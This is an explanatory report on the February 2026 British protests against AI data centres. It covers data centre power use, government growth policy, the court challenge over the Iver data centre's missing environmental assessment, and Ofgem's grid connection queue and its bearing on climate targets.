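# The February 2026 protests against AI data centres in Britain

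## Data centres in Britain and how they get permission

On 27 and 28 February 2026, people across Britain protested against very large data centres built for artificial intelligence (AI). The environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated the protests, and organisers said the data centres threaten the UK's climate targets and strain local power, water and land.

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of servers, the computers that store, process and send data for other machines. When someone opens an email, streams a film or puts a question to a chatbot, the work happens in a data centre. Clark (2025), in *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, sorts them by owner and use. An enterprise data centre is run by an organisation, such as a bank, for its own systems. A co-location data centre belongs to a landlord who supplies power, cooling and security and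 rents space to firms that bring their own servers. Hyperscale data centres are very large, like those Amazon, Microsoft and Google build. They can cover hundreds of thousands of square metres and draw more than 100 megawatts (MW). The categories overlap, since a hyperscale building may well belong to a co-location landlord.

AI data centres differ from ordinary ones in the equipment inside. Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, while AI servers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs packed closely together use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so they need heavier cooling. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) divides the work of AI data centres into training, which builds an AI model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer its users. Training can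 happen almost anywhere with enough electricity because nobody is waiting for a reply, but some inference has to happen near the user because distance adds delay. Much of the argument over whether Britain needs these data centres is about how much of each kind of work they will do.

### Why megawatts

Power limits how much equipment a site can run, so the industry measures data centres by their capacity, the most power a site can draw at one moment. DSIT estimates that one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, can run about a million high-end GPUs. Capacity alone is a poor guide to a site's annual electricity use, which also depends on its load factor, or average power use divided by capacity. A 100 MW site would use 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year at full capacity and half that at a load factor of 50%.

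The UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity, and data centres use about 2.5% of its electricity, according to *Data centres* (Hewitt, 2026), the November 2026 update of the Commons Library briefing. Both figures are uncertain because operators do not have to register and official bodies count different things. For 2024, DSIT put capacity at around 1.8 GW across some 330 sites, while another government estimate, covering only co-location sites in Great Britain, was 1.6 GW.

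Meter readings now give a better measure of data centres' electricity use than estimates from capacity. In the official statistical article *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*, Shah (2026) matched electricity meters by hand to 242 data centres. These sites used 4.5 TWh in 2024, or 2% of the electricity that Great Britain took from the grid. The count leaves out enterprise sites, so 2.5% for the whole sector is plausible. For 2023, the meters showed 4.1 TWh, while the electricity system operator had modelled 7.6 TWh from capacity figures and an assumed rate of use.

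Annual use of 4.5 TWh from 1.6 GW of capacity implies a load factor of about a third. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the metered use includes cooling and some hyperscale sites that the 1.6 GW leaves out. Multiplying the capacity of today's data centres by the hours in a year therefore overstates their electricity use roughly threefold. New AI sites may run much closer to full capacity.

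Data centres cluster, so their share of electricity use is much higher in some places than nationally. In Slough, west of London, they used 65% of grid electricity in 2024, and their consumption had doubled in four years. In neighbouring Hillingdon they used 28%.

### The government's case for more

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 wanted many more data centres built quickly. In September 2024 it designated them critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The status lets government support the sector in an emergency and, as Clark notes, helps protect sites from emergency power cuts. It changed no law at the time, as the law firm CMS pointed out, and it does not grant planning permission. In planning disputes, it serves as evidence that ministers think data centres matter.

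The policy is based on ministers' forecast in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) that the UK would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable capacity by 2030, three times its total capacity at the time. The consultancy McKinsey did the modelling, and DSIT's evidence annex describes the results as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. McKinsey's middle scenario for 2030 is 6.3 GW for all computing, not just AI, so the roadmap uses "AI-capable" loosely.

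AI Growth Zones are the main means of reaching that goal. In these areas, the government helps developers of the largest sites get planning permission and a grid connection, the two usual obstacles. DSIT wanted each zone to serve at least 500 MW of demand by 2030, and one to pass 1 GW. The five zones include the pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire and sites in Wales, the North East and Scotland. Under DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), projects in the zones would get priority for grid capacity that other projects give up. From April 2027, data centres in the zones would also get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, where extra demand can use wind power that the grid cannot carry south.

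DSIT estimated that a 500 MW site could save up to £80 million a year. If DSIT assumed the full Scottish discount, that estimate implies a load factor of about 76%, more than double that of existing sites.

Security was one of ministers' two main reasons for wanting the capacity in Britain. The health service and the armed forces hold data that should not leave the country, and renting computing abroad exposes Britain to other governments' decisions and to broken supply chains. This is a good argument for some data centres, but a weaker one for 6 GW of them. DSIT expected the whole public sector to need up to 0.2 GW by 2030, and concluded that existing sites already meet the demand for computing that has to stay in the UK. Private users such as banks and makers of driverless cars also have work that needs to be done in Britain, but DSIT accepted that most training can go overseas, where electricity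 is often cheaper.

The other reason was economic growth. DSIT cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that widespread use of AI could add up to 1.5% to annual productivity growth. That gain comes from using AI, and British firms can use models that run in other countries. The government argued that a country short of computing capacity pays more for it, waits longer for it and loses its AI companies to places that have it. That may be true of Britain without the data centres, but nobody has measured it.

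### Jobs and money

Ministers, MPs and journalists usually cite an industry estimate of what data centres contribute to the economy. In *Foundations for the future* (2024), the technology trade association techUK estimated this contribution at £4.7 billion a year in gross value added (the value of what an industry produces minus what it buys in). It also credited data centres with 43,500 jobs and £640 million in tax. Data centre operators were among the report's sponsors.

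techUK's *Annex I*, a separate document, explains the method and acknowledges that little data was available. The consultants began with 225 data centres in a government energy-efficiency scheme and doubled the number to 450 to allow for enterprise sites. They had two figures for staff per site, 20 from one member of techUK's data centre council and 88 from a study of the operator Equinix, and used the midpoint, 54. Multiplying 450 by 54 gives the 24,300 people who supposedly work in data centres directly. Using 20 staff per site would have given 9,000, and using 88 would have given 39,600.

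techUK reached its figures of 43,500 jobs and £4.7 billion by adding the work that data centres support among suppliers and in the shops where their staff spend their wages. The multipliers it used came from earlier studies, many of them of single sites abroad. In those studies, each direct job corresponded to between 1.45 and 22.4 jobs in total, and techUK averaged across a narrower range.

No official figures exist to check these estimates. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) says it cannot separate out data centres' output or investment because it classifies each business by its main activity, so a property company that owns data centres is counted as a property company. techUK thinks its own numbers are too low because it probably missed some sites, and it may be right about the number of sites. The staffing assumption is harder to defend, because many data centres can operate with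 around 20 full-time staff, according to the University of Bath's *The economic pros and cons of building more and more data centres* (2025).

Staffing also does not rise in proportion to a data centre's size, which matters most for hyperscale sites. Blackstone, an American investment firm, plans a £10 billion, 720 MW campus of up to ten data centres near Blyth in Northumberland. In 2024 the government announced that the campus would support 4,000 jobs. According to Clark, ministers later told Parliament that this figure included 1,200 construction jobs and 2,700 jobs among suppliers and in the wider economy. The campus would have up to 400 permanent on-site jobs, according to planning documents.

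At Blyth, that is £25 million of investment per permanent job, and a little over half a job per megawatt. The average site in techUK's model has 6.3 MW and 54 staff, or between eight and nine jobs per megawatt. techUK forecasts 40,200 extra operational jobs by 2035 if capacity grows by 15% a year instead of 10%. This assumes that jobs grow in proportion to capacity, but the Blyth figures suggest that they don't.

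A data centre's local taxes may be worth more to the area that hosts it than its payroll. English councils in growth zones will keep all of the increase in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. DSIT expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

### From application to court

Planning is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own rules. This section describes the English system as it stood in February 2026, before the changes later that year.

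Most data centres begin with an application to the local council. The council must follow its published local plan unless other relevant considerations justify departing from it. One such consideration is the National Planning Policy Framework, the government's planning policy for England, which did not mention data centres until December 2024. Buckinghamshire Council cited this omission when it opposed a 147 MW scheme near Slough. It argued that without a national policy on where data centres should go, it could not accept that this one had to be on protected land. The Secretary of State refused permission in October 2023. Under the revised framework, councils should identify suitable sites for data centres and take account of the industry's particular location needs.

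Data centres are not on the list of projects that always need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a formal study of a project's likely significant effects on the environment. The council therefore "screens" the scheme early on to decide whether such effects are likely. If they are, the developer must submit a full environmental statement, the public can comment on it, and the council cannot lawfully grant permission without taking it into account. If they are not, the developer submits only the narrower reports the council asks for. The outcome of the dispute at Iver in Buckinghamshire depended on a screening decision.

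Many of the contested sites are in the Green Belt, the land around London and some other cities that planning policy keeps open to stop towns from spreading. Most new building there counts as "inappropriate", so a developer has to show "very special circumstances" that clearly outweigh the harm. The December 2024 framework loosened this rule for "grey belt", Green Belt land that does little to serve the policy's purposes, if the developer can show an unmet need. Data centre developers usually argue that the country needs the capacity and that no other site will do. Cloud companies group their buildings a few kilometres apart so that one can take over if another fails, which means some schemes have to be near Slough. The argument for a specific location is much weaker when the site is meant for AI training.

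A council that approves a large scheme usually signs a contract with the developer under section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. This section 106 agreement also binds later owners of the land. It might require the developer to pay for road works or local training. The council may only ask for what the development makes necessary, so it cannot use the agreement to take a general share of the profits.

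If the council refuses, or takes too long, the developer can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a government agency. An inspector normally decides the appeal, but the Secretary of State can take it over. The Secretary of State can also "call in" an application before the council has decided it. Residents who object to an approval have no right of appeal. Shortly after the 2024 election, Angela Rayner, then the Secretary of State, took over the decisions on two hyperscale schemes that councils had blocked on Green Belt land. Ministers approved both. Clark reports that they cited the demand for capacity and the risk that the investment would go elsewhere in Europe.

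A developer can ask for a data centre to be treated as a nationally significant infrastructure project, in which case a minister decides the application instead of the council. DSIT expected only a small number of very large projects to take this route, and admitted that decisions often take longer than the intended 18 months.

Objectors' only remaining option is judicial review. They have six weeks to ask the High Court to examine whether the decision was lawful, for example whether the council or minister misread the law or skipped a required step. The judge does not consider whether the data centre is a good idea. If the objectors win, the court usually cancels the permission and the application goes back for a new decision, which can be another approval. Even so, a win may delay the developer by a year or more.

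### Three climate targets

Britain has three climate targets, and a data centre affects each differently. Clean Power 2030 is the government's aim for clean sources to produce at least 95% of Great Britain's electricity by 2030. It covers only electricity and is a policy with no statute behind it. Carbon budgets are legal limits under the Climate Change Act 2008. Each one caps the UK's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years, including those from cars, boilers, farms and factories as well as power stations. The same Act requires the UK to reach net zero by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

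As a rough illustration, suppose power stations generate 300 TWh a year, 95% of it clean. If data centres added 15 TWh of demand and gas plants met all of it, the clean share would fall to about 90%, and Britain would badly miss its 2030 aim. But the extra gas would emit about 6 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than 2% of the average annual emissions allowed under the carbon budget for 2028 to 2032.

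Oliver Hayes, head of campaigns at Global Action Plan, said in Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* that data centre construction was putting "the UK's climate targets at risk". He did not say which targets he meant.

### The campaigners

Global Action Plan has existed for about 35 years and has long worked on clean air and with schools. It told a House of Commons committee that it had been looking at data centres for only the last couple of years. In its petition, *Stop Dirty Data Centres*, it says the largest planned site would use more than double the electricity of all the households in Wales. Wales has about 1.4 million households, and at the energy regulator's typical 2,700 kilowatt-hours each, double their consumption is about 7.6 TWh a year. A 1 GW campus, such as the one planned near Elsham in Lincolnshire, would use that much only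 if it averaged about 86% of its full capacity. At the one-third typical of today's data centres, it would use less than the Welsh households do.

Foxglove, founded in 2019, is a non-profit group of lawyers and campaigners that challenges governments and technology companies, often in court. Before the protests, Foxglove and Global Action Plan had fought one case together, over the data centre at Iver.

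## The court case over the Iver data centre, 2024 to 2026

Woodlands Park is a former quarry and landfill at Iver in Buckinghamshire, with 22 hectares of grass and brambles between the M25 motorway and the River Colne. It is Green Belt land inside the Slough cluster of data centres. The developer Greystoke Land has twice sought permission to build there. Ministers refused its first scheme, for 147 MW, in October 2023. In March 2024 Greystoke and a partner, Altrad UK, applied for a smaller version, with two buildings instead of three, less than half the floor space and 90 MW of capacity. Buckinghamshire Council refused it on 25 June 2024.

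The council was defending the Green Belt and the landscape more than the climate. It had told the developers that they did not need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*. In a joint statement with Greystoke for the appeal, it also agreed that the need for data centres was "overwhelming" and that details of low-carbon energy could wait until after outline permission. Foxglove and Global Action Plan, rather than the council, objected to the lack of an EIA.

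### Approval on appeal

Greystoke appealed, and in October 2024 the new Labour government took over the decision. An inspector, S R G Baird, held a public inquiry that December and recommended approval in April 2025. Matthew Pennycook, the planning minister in Angela Rayner's department, granted outline permission on her behalf on 9 July 2025. Some press reports date the approval to April, probably because the inspector's report is dated that month.

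The decision letter from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2025) shows that Baird and Pennycook reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Baird thought the land did too much to contain London's sprawl to count as grey belt, so Greystoke had to show very special circumstances, and Baird found that it had. Pennycook thought the motorway, the river and the existing buildings nearby would contain the development anyway, and classed the land as grey belt. This meant the data centre was no longer "inappropriate", so Pennycook gave no weight to the harm to the Green Belt's openness and counted only the harm to the landscape against the scheme.

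Jobs, investment and the need for data centres counted in the scheme's favour. Nobody at the inquiry disputed an estimate that the Slough cluster would need another 2,486 MW of capacity between 2024 and 2029. That is more than the capacity of all the data centres now in the UK, and Greystoke's scheme would supply less than 4% of the extra capacity needed. Pennycook also gave moderate weight to the climate benefit of the scheme's solar panels, heat pumps and good rating for sustainable construction.

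The Iver data centre was the third hyperscale data centre that Labour ministers had approved in the Green Belt, according to *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* (2025), an article from Francis Taylor Building, the chambers of Greystoke's barrister. The others were at Court Lane, also in Iver, and at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire.

### Doing without an EIA

The Planning Inspectorate had screened the scheme and concluded that it did not need an EIA. The council and an earlier Secretary of State had concluded the same about the larger 147 MW scheme. When Foxglove and Global Action Plan objected at the inquiry, Baird gave two reasons for agreeing with the Inspectorate. Air would cool the servers, so the site would need no more water than other commercial premises of its size. The unnamed global data centre operator that had agreed to buy the site also already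 had a grid connection, which the grid operator had seen no reason to restrict. Pennycook agreed with Baird in a single sentence.

Baird's point about electricity addresses whether the local network can deliver the power, but not the emissions from generating it. A 90 MW site would use 0.26 TWh a year at the one-third load factor of today's data centres and 0.79 TWh at full capacity, as much as roughly 100,000 to 290,000 typical homes.

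The screening had considered energy separately, using the application's Energy Statement and Sustainability Statement, which described measures to reduce the scheme's impact. One measure was to adopt the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry pledge that covers low-carbon electricity. The central question in the court case was whether anyone could hold the developer to such measures.

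### The claim

Foxglove and Global Action Plan went to the High Court in August 2025. Global Action Plan (2025) described the claim as a "planning statutory review", the formal route for challenging a minister's decision on an appeal. It works much like a judicial review, and most lawyers and reporters called it one. By January 2026 more than 900 people had given over £22,500 towards the costs.

The two groups argued that the law required an EIA, and that ministers had ignored the scheme's water use, electricity demand and carbon emissions. They also called it irrational to credit the scheme with climate benefits when its renewable energy commitments covered only a fraction of its power use, according to *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025), a statement from their solicitors, Leigh Day.

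A narrower argument persuaded the government. A planning authority may take promised measures into account when it screens a scheme. If a developer has to run its servers on low-carbon power, for instance, the authority can reasonably expect the emissions to be small. But if the developer can drop the promise after getting permission, large emissions are still possible, and the authority has no good reason to rule them out.

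The promise was easy to drop at Woodlands Park because none of the permission's 49 conditions mentions the pact. The closest is condition 6, which requires at least 10% of the site's "regulated energy" to come from renewable or low-carbon sources. In the building regulations, that term covers uses such as heating and lighting but excludes plug-in equipment, which in a data centre means the servers. Greystoke or a later owner could therefore have met the condition while running the servers on whatever the grid supplied.

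Greystoke had only outline permission, which settles the principle of a development and leaves "reserved matters", such as layout and appearance, for the council to approve later. The government first argued, in its defence of 16 September 2025, that the council could secure the missing measures at that stage. The council and Greystoke had assumed much the same in their joint statement before the inquiry.

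Then the Supreme Court decided *CG Fry*, a case about a housing development in Somerset and nutrient pollution in protected wetlands. The judges limited the reasons a planning authority can use to delay a scheme that already has outline permission. After the ruling, the government no longer believed the council could insist on the climate measures at the reserved matters stage, and it had no other way to show that the measures would bind the developer.

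### The government's letter

On 19 January 2026, three days before the first hearing, the Government Legal Department conceded the case in a letter, which Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* quotes at length. The government accepted that it had made a "serious logical error" by relying on measures to avoid an environmental impact assessment (EIA) and then failing to secure those measures. It also accepted that its reasons for not requiring an EIA were "inadequate" and that the court should quash the permission.

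The government made no admissions on the rest of the claim, including the claimants' arguments that the screening had to cover the emissions from running the computers and that the Energy Statement dealt only with the administrative parts of the building.

The government had admitted only that its reasons for ruling that the scheme did not need an EIA were bad. A minister could still have reached the same conclusion for better reasons, for example after the developer had signed a binding promise. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day, made the concession sound broader. In *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026), the firm wrote that the government had acknowledged it was wrong to rule that no EIA was needed. Its solicitor Rowan Smith added that the government now agreed that impacts such as energy use must be assessed before a planning decision.

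If the only error was that nobody had secured the measures, a contract would fix it. But if the screening also had to include the servers' electricity use, Greystoke and most other hyperscale developers might need a full EIA.

### Greystoke fights on

Greystoke was also a party to the case, so the government's concession did not end it. Greystoke was the only opposing party to attend the High Court on 22 January. Parke (2026) reported for the Press Association, in *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre*, that the ministry, the council and Altrad did not attend.

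David Wolfe KC, for the campaigners, told the court that ministers had considered the electricity demand of the offices but not of the servers and their cooling. Jonathan Welch, for Greystoke, replied that the claim rested on a "false premise". He also argued that the decision not to require an EIA had an "entirely proper and lawful basis", according to Fullbrook in *Government accepts it wrongly approved data centre*. The judge, Sir Peter Lane, let the claim go ahead on every ground. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim is arguable, so Lane did not find that Greystoke was wrong.

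Greystoke did not comment to Computer Weekly, but its position is understandable. Over several years, everyone with the power to ask for an EIA had declined to, even for a scheme with more than twice the floor space. The council had agreed in writing that the energy details could be provided later. The inspector had described a £1 billion investment and called the consequences of losing it "extremely significant". Greystoke's specific answer on water was air cooling. Its case was weakest on the electricity for the servers, a problem that a secured grid connection did not solve.

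The other reason to fight was delay. The law firm Gowling WLG thought that waiting for a new decision could delay the developer by two years or more. In *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*, the firm also predicted that ministers would almost certainly refuse the scheme the second time, because they would probably need an environmental impact assessment. That seems too strong, because ministers can still approve a scheme after an assessment, and these ministers had already decided that the need for data centres outweighed a significant harm to the landscape. Gowling itself called the concession a "procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn".

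### The settlement

The case was still open when campaigners held a flash mob in Iver during the February protests. It ended in mid-April 2026, when Greystoke accepted that it would have to make its environmental measures binding through a contract with the council. The claimants announced this in Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* and Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026), which share most of their text. Neither group gave the contract's terms, although Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan welcomed its "renewable energy commitments".

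Neither group said what happened to the permission. They had asked the court to quash it, and in January the government had agreed that the court should. If the court had done so, the campaigners would have had good reason to announce it. Instead they wrote about the contract, and Global Action Plan added that the people of Iver were still facing a data centre they did not want. The claimants most likely settled and left the July 2025 permission standing, but the court may instead have quashed it by consent, with the contract intended for use in a new decision.

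If the permission stands, Greystoke has until July 2028 to submit its detailed plans, and the council can no longer object in principle to a data centre at Iver. If the court quashed it, Greystoke has no permission until ministers decide again.

A contract signed in 2026 removes most of the practical harm caused by the error in the 2025 reasoning, though it cannot correct the reasoning itself. The claimants were free to stop there, but by doing so they gave up the chance of a ruling on the servers' emissions.

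### Whether the case set a precedent

The outcome set no legal precedent, although both groups claimed that it "establishes the precedent" that developers' environmental claims must be concrete and enforceable. A High Court judgment in their favour would have bound councils and planning inspectors across England, and other High Court judges would normally have followed it. A concession commits the government only in that case, and ministers can argue the opposite in the next one. If a judge rules only that a claim is arguable, lawyers cannot normally cite that ruling as authority in later cases. The contract binds only the owners of the Iver site.

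Other developers have to take *CG Fry* into account because it is a Supreme Court judgment. Any developer that relies on environmental promises to avoid an EIA, and plans to settle the details after outline permission, now has the same problem as Greystoke. The campaigners' rule is therefore close to being good law, mostly because of *CG Fry*, which was a dispute about housing in Somerset.

The concession could not reopen the earlier approvals at Court Lane and Abbots Langley, which ministers had granted without an EIA, because the six-week period for challenging them had long passed. After the January letter, Foxglove's Tom Hegarty and the IT consultant Mark Butcher argued in Computer Weekly's *UK government datacentre planning decisions queried over environmental oversight admission* that similar projects deserved another look. Butcher's best point was that each site can look manageable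 alone, but without EIAs nobody has to assess the combined effect of several sites on power and water supplies in the same area. The ministry did not respond.

The case has probably changed what developers do. Gowling told its clients to assume that a hyperscale scheme needs an EIA unless they can robustly show otherwise, and to legally secure any climate measures before the decision. In November 2026, *Data Centers in the UK* (2026), by another law firm, WilmerHale, still told developers of large hyperscale sites to check carefully whether they needed one. Requiring EIAs may not burden developers much. John Booth, a consultant to the industry, told Computer Weekly that when a council does not ask for an EIA, the developer probably carries one out anyway and doesn't submit it. If he is right, compulsory EIAs would mainly let the public read them.

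Councils have been slower to change. Central Bedfordshire Council approved a large data centre at Houghton Regis without an EIA, and by December 2026 Foxglove was preparing a legal challenge, according to Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026). Foxglove says the council did not properly assess the greenhouse gas emissions. A judgment in the Iver case might have settled how far a council must assess emissions at the screening stage, but there was no judgment, so Foxglove will have to argue the point again.

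### What the claimants got

Before the case, Greystoke's climate measures were largely voluntary. If Greystoke signs the contract as agreed, the council will be able to enforce them in court, including against the operator that was due to buy the site. That is a gain because the company that makes promises at a planning inquiry is often not the one that will run the servers. But the council will decide whether to enforce the measures, and the campaigners cannot sue because they are not party to the contract.

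The claimants did not stop the scheme or get an EIA for Woodlands Park. They also did not get compulsory EIAs for all data centres, which they had requested in a February policy letter to the government. Hayes was pleased with the renewable energy commitments but said that local people were still "having to tolerate being neighbours with Big Tech", with no clear account of why the data centre was needed. Global Action Plan called for a moratorium on new data centres until the government has worked out how many the country needs. Leigh Tugwood, co-chair of the Iver Heath Residents' Association, also wanted a moratorium and said that holding developers to their word was "the bare minimum".

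## The grid queue and the carbon budgets, February 2026

The Iver case was about one 90 MW site. Two weeks before the protests, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, reported in *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) that about 140 data centres seeking a grid connection could need about 50 GW. Protesters used this figure more than any other in February 2026. Demand in Great Britain peaked at 45 GW on 11 February. Friends of the Earth said in the BBC's *Miliband says climate impact of data centres is uncertain* that if all these data centres came online, they could use more electricity each day than the whole country does now.

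The 50 GW is what developers have asked for, and they will probably never build most of it.

### How the queue works

A developer who wants power for a data centre applies to connect to the local distribution network or, for most of the largest sites, the high-voltage transmission network. Engineers study what the site would need, and the developer receives a connection offer, often for a date years away. Once the developer accepts, the site has a place in the queue and the network companies have to plan for it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body that plans Britain's electricity system, manages the transmission queue.

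Between November 2024 and June 2025, the grid capacity that electricity users had contracted for rose from 41 GW to 125 GW. The total includes factories, transport and hydrogen plants as well as data centres. It rose partly because the rules are looser for projects that use electricity than for those that supply it. Power stations and batteries have to show that they are ready to go ahead and that Britain needs them for Clean Power 2030, while data centres only have to show that they are ready. Ofgem accepts that this was a mistake, made to avoid holding back economic growth.

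In July 2026, Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on clearing the queue, put the total higher, at about 315 data centres and 73 GW. The increase since February mostly reflects better counting. The protesters' February figure understated the total because it came from a voluntary NESO survey, which many developers evidently did not answer. The July figure covers the same 125 GW queue, and in evidence to MPs, NESO gave almost the same total, 72.8 GW, from data that the network companies had supplied in 2025.

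Very large sites account for nearly all of the data centre capacity in the grid queue. Forty projects of 500 MW or more make up 43% of it, and another 166 projects of between 100 and 500 MW make up half. The average data centre operating in Britain in 2025 had a capacity of 12 MW.

### Why developers apply for power they may never use

Developers have traditionally paid little more than the cost of the paperwork and engineering studies to join the queue. Land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them, and a developer can join the queue without committing to build a data centre.

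Many applicants do not intend to run a data centre. Some own land that they hope to sell. Others are "powered land" developers, who find a site, obtain planning permission and a grid connection, and sell the package to a company that will build there. They often apply for several sites in case some fail, and selling one may be enough to make the whole portfolio profitable. Far fewer companies want to fill a large data centre with servers, so several applications may depend on the same customer. Owners of other kinds of project have also switched to data centres. Between May 2024 and August 2025, battery projects with at least 9 GW of capacity in the transmission queue made this change.

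The cost makes it unlikely that everything in the queue will be built. At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt, 73 GW would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

Projects that nobody will build still do harm, because network companies may plan expensive new lines for them and they hold capacity that other projects could use. Ofgem has proposed that developers of data centres above 40 MW should deposit between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, or about £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW site. They would get the money back when the site connected and lose it if the project collapsed. They would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer and had ordered the main electrical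 equipment. Of 120 organisations that responded to the idea of a fee, 76 supported it and 14 opposed it. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026.

### The 71 committed projects

According to Ofgem's February document, developers of 71 of the 140 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, said they had reached a final investment decision, normally the point at which a company commits the money to build. Ofgem took this as a sign that the queue contained many mature projects as well as many hopeless ones.

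Twenty gigawatts would still be ten times the UK's present data centre capacity. At £9.5 million per megawatt, it would cost £190 billion, as much as 19 campuses like the one planned at Blyth. Developers seem unlikely to have firmly committed that much by the end of 2025. They were describing their own projects in a voluntary survey while Ofgem was considering how to remove weak projects from the queue, so they had good reason to sound committed. In March 2026 NESO sent a compulsory request for information to the projects in the transmission queue.

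The 71 projects are better evidence of serious interest than the full 50 GW, but they are still not a forecast.

### From gigawatts to electricity use

Comparing 50 GW with a peak of 45 GW is reasonable for planning grid capacity. Emissions, however, depend on the electricity used over a whole year, which depends on the load factor. At a load factor of 90%, 50 GW of demand would use about 394 TWh a year (50 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9).

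| Data centres | Capacity | Yearly use at a one-third load factor | Yearly use at a 90% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 71 reporting financial commitment | 20 GW | 58 TWh | 158 TWh |
| February figure | 50 GW | 146 TWh | 394 TWh |
| July figure | 73 GW | 213 TWh | 576 TWh |

The UK's electricity demand averaged about 37 GW in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, or about 324 TWh over the year. The Friends of the Earth claim is therefore true if the data centres run at more than 74% of their 50 GW capacity. AI data centres might do that, but today's data centres run at about a third of capacity, and at that rate the 50 GW would use less than half as much electricity as the country does now.

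Companies told NESO that a data centre takes seven years on average to reach its full load after it connects, and NESO thinks some of the largest sites may never use all the capacity they have reserved. The 50 GW of connection requests is also spread over the years to 2039.

### What the grid operator expects

NESO expects far less data centre capacity than the queue implies. Its 2025 scenarios put capacity in 2030 at 3.7 to 6.3 GW, with a central forecast of 5.2 GW using just over 20 TWh a year, which implies a load factor of about 44%. By November 2026 the range for 2030 was much the same, at 4 to 6 GW, according to a NESO source in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), an article in *The Ecologist*. For 2050 the source gave 6 to 15 GW, using 30 to 71 TWh a year, or 9% to 22% of the electricity the whole country uses now. Even the 20 GW of supposedly committed projects is more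 than NESO's highest figure for 2050.

These scenarios also have weaknesses. Meter readings later showed that NESO's estimate for 2023 was nearly double what data centres used. Its longer-range scenarios explore routes to net zero, so they are poor evidence that a boom in data centres could not make Britain miss that goal. But NESO has less reason than a landowner to exaggerate, and its figure for 2030 is close to the 6 GW that ministers want. A protester who quotes 50 GW is using a figure about eight times what ministers want.

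Global Action Plan said the data centres would "jeopardise our move to clean power by 2030". The queue is weak evidence for this. *The Times* calculated that the 50 GW in the queue was about five times what the government had assumed when it planned for clean power, according to Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs* (2026). If so, ministers had allowed for roughly 10 GW, which is more than NESO expects by 2030. Data centres could still contribute to Britain missing the target if new wind and solar farms are late, because gas would then have to supply much of the extra demand.

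### Twice the households of Wales

Global Action Plan's claim about Welsh households would be true of a 1 GW campus only if the site averaged 86% of its capacity. The queue includes at least one 1.5 GW site, which would need to average only 58%. The claim is therefore possible for a very large AI site, but no data centre of that size operates in Britain, and the campaign assumed that one would run at high load all year.

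The Morning Star's *Climate activists organise against big tech data centres* reported that the largest site would use double the electricity of "all of Wales". The newspaper, or whoever briefed it, probably dropped the word "households". Households use only about a third of Britain's electricity. If the same is true in Wales, Wales uses around 11 TWh a year in total, and a data centre would need to draw about 2.5 GW day and night to use twice that, far more than any site in the queue would draw.

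### Homes waiting for a connection

Global Action Plan also said that data centres would delay housing. This can happen because homes and data centres often rely on the same substations. If a network company has promised a substation's spare capacity to a data centre, it can't also promise that capacity to a housebuilder.

In the best-known example, the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in the west London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow in 2022 that some large developments might have to wait until the mid-2030s for a connection, largely because data centres had reserved so much of the local capacity. The network companies later found ways to connect some of the homes sooner. The campaigners therefore had a good case in west London, but the evidence elsewhere is more general. Ofgem and ministers agree that speculative projects hold up viable ones, and the energy minister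 Michael Shanks told Computer Weekly that such applications had made the queue grow "exponentially". This does not show how many homes have had to wait.

Even if most of the queue is speculative, the housing argument still holds, because a data centre that is never built can block a housing estate for years. The climate argument depends on the data centres being built, since they emit nothing otherwise. Ofgem's fee should therefore help housebuilders more than the climate. It would remove projects that were never going to use any power, and the remaining data centres would connect sooner.

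### The question to Miliband

While campaigners cited the grid queue, MPs were trying to find out what the government expected. Parliament was due to set the Seventh Carbon Budget, the cap on emissions for 2038 to 2042, by the end of June 2026. The Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, had recommended a level in February 2025 without mentioning data centres.

A carbon budget has no separate allowance for data centres. If a gas plant burns more fuel to supply one, the emissions count towards the cap even if nobody predicted them. The forecast of data centres' electricity use matters because it determines how much clean power the government plans to build and how far other parts of the economy have to cut emissions. If data centres use more than forecast, staying within the budget requires more clean power or deeper cuts elsewhere.

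In an October 2025 letter, campaigners had asked Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, whether the government's next carbon plan would include emissions from data centres (Foxglove, *Data centres and the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan*, 2025). According to Carbon Brief, the government acknowledged in its 2025 plan for its 2035 climate target that AI growth was "not factored into" the plan's emissions projections.

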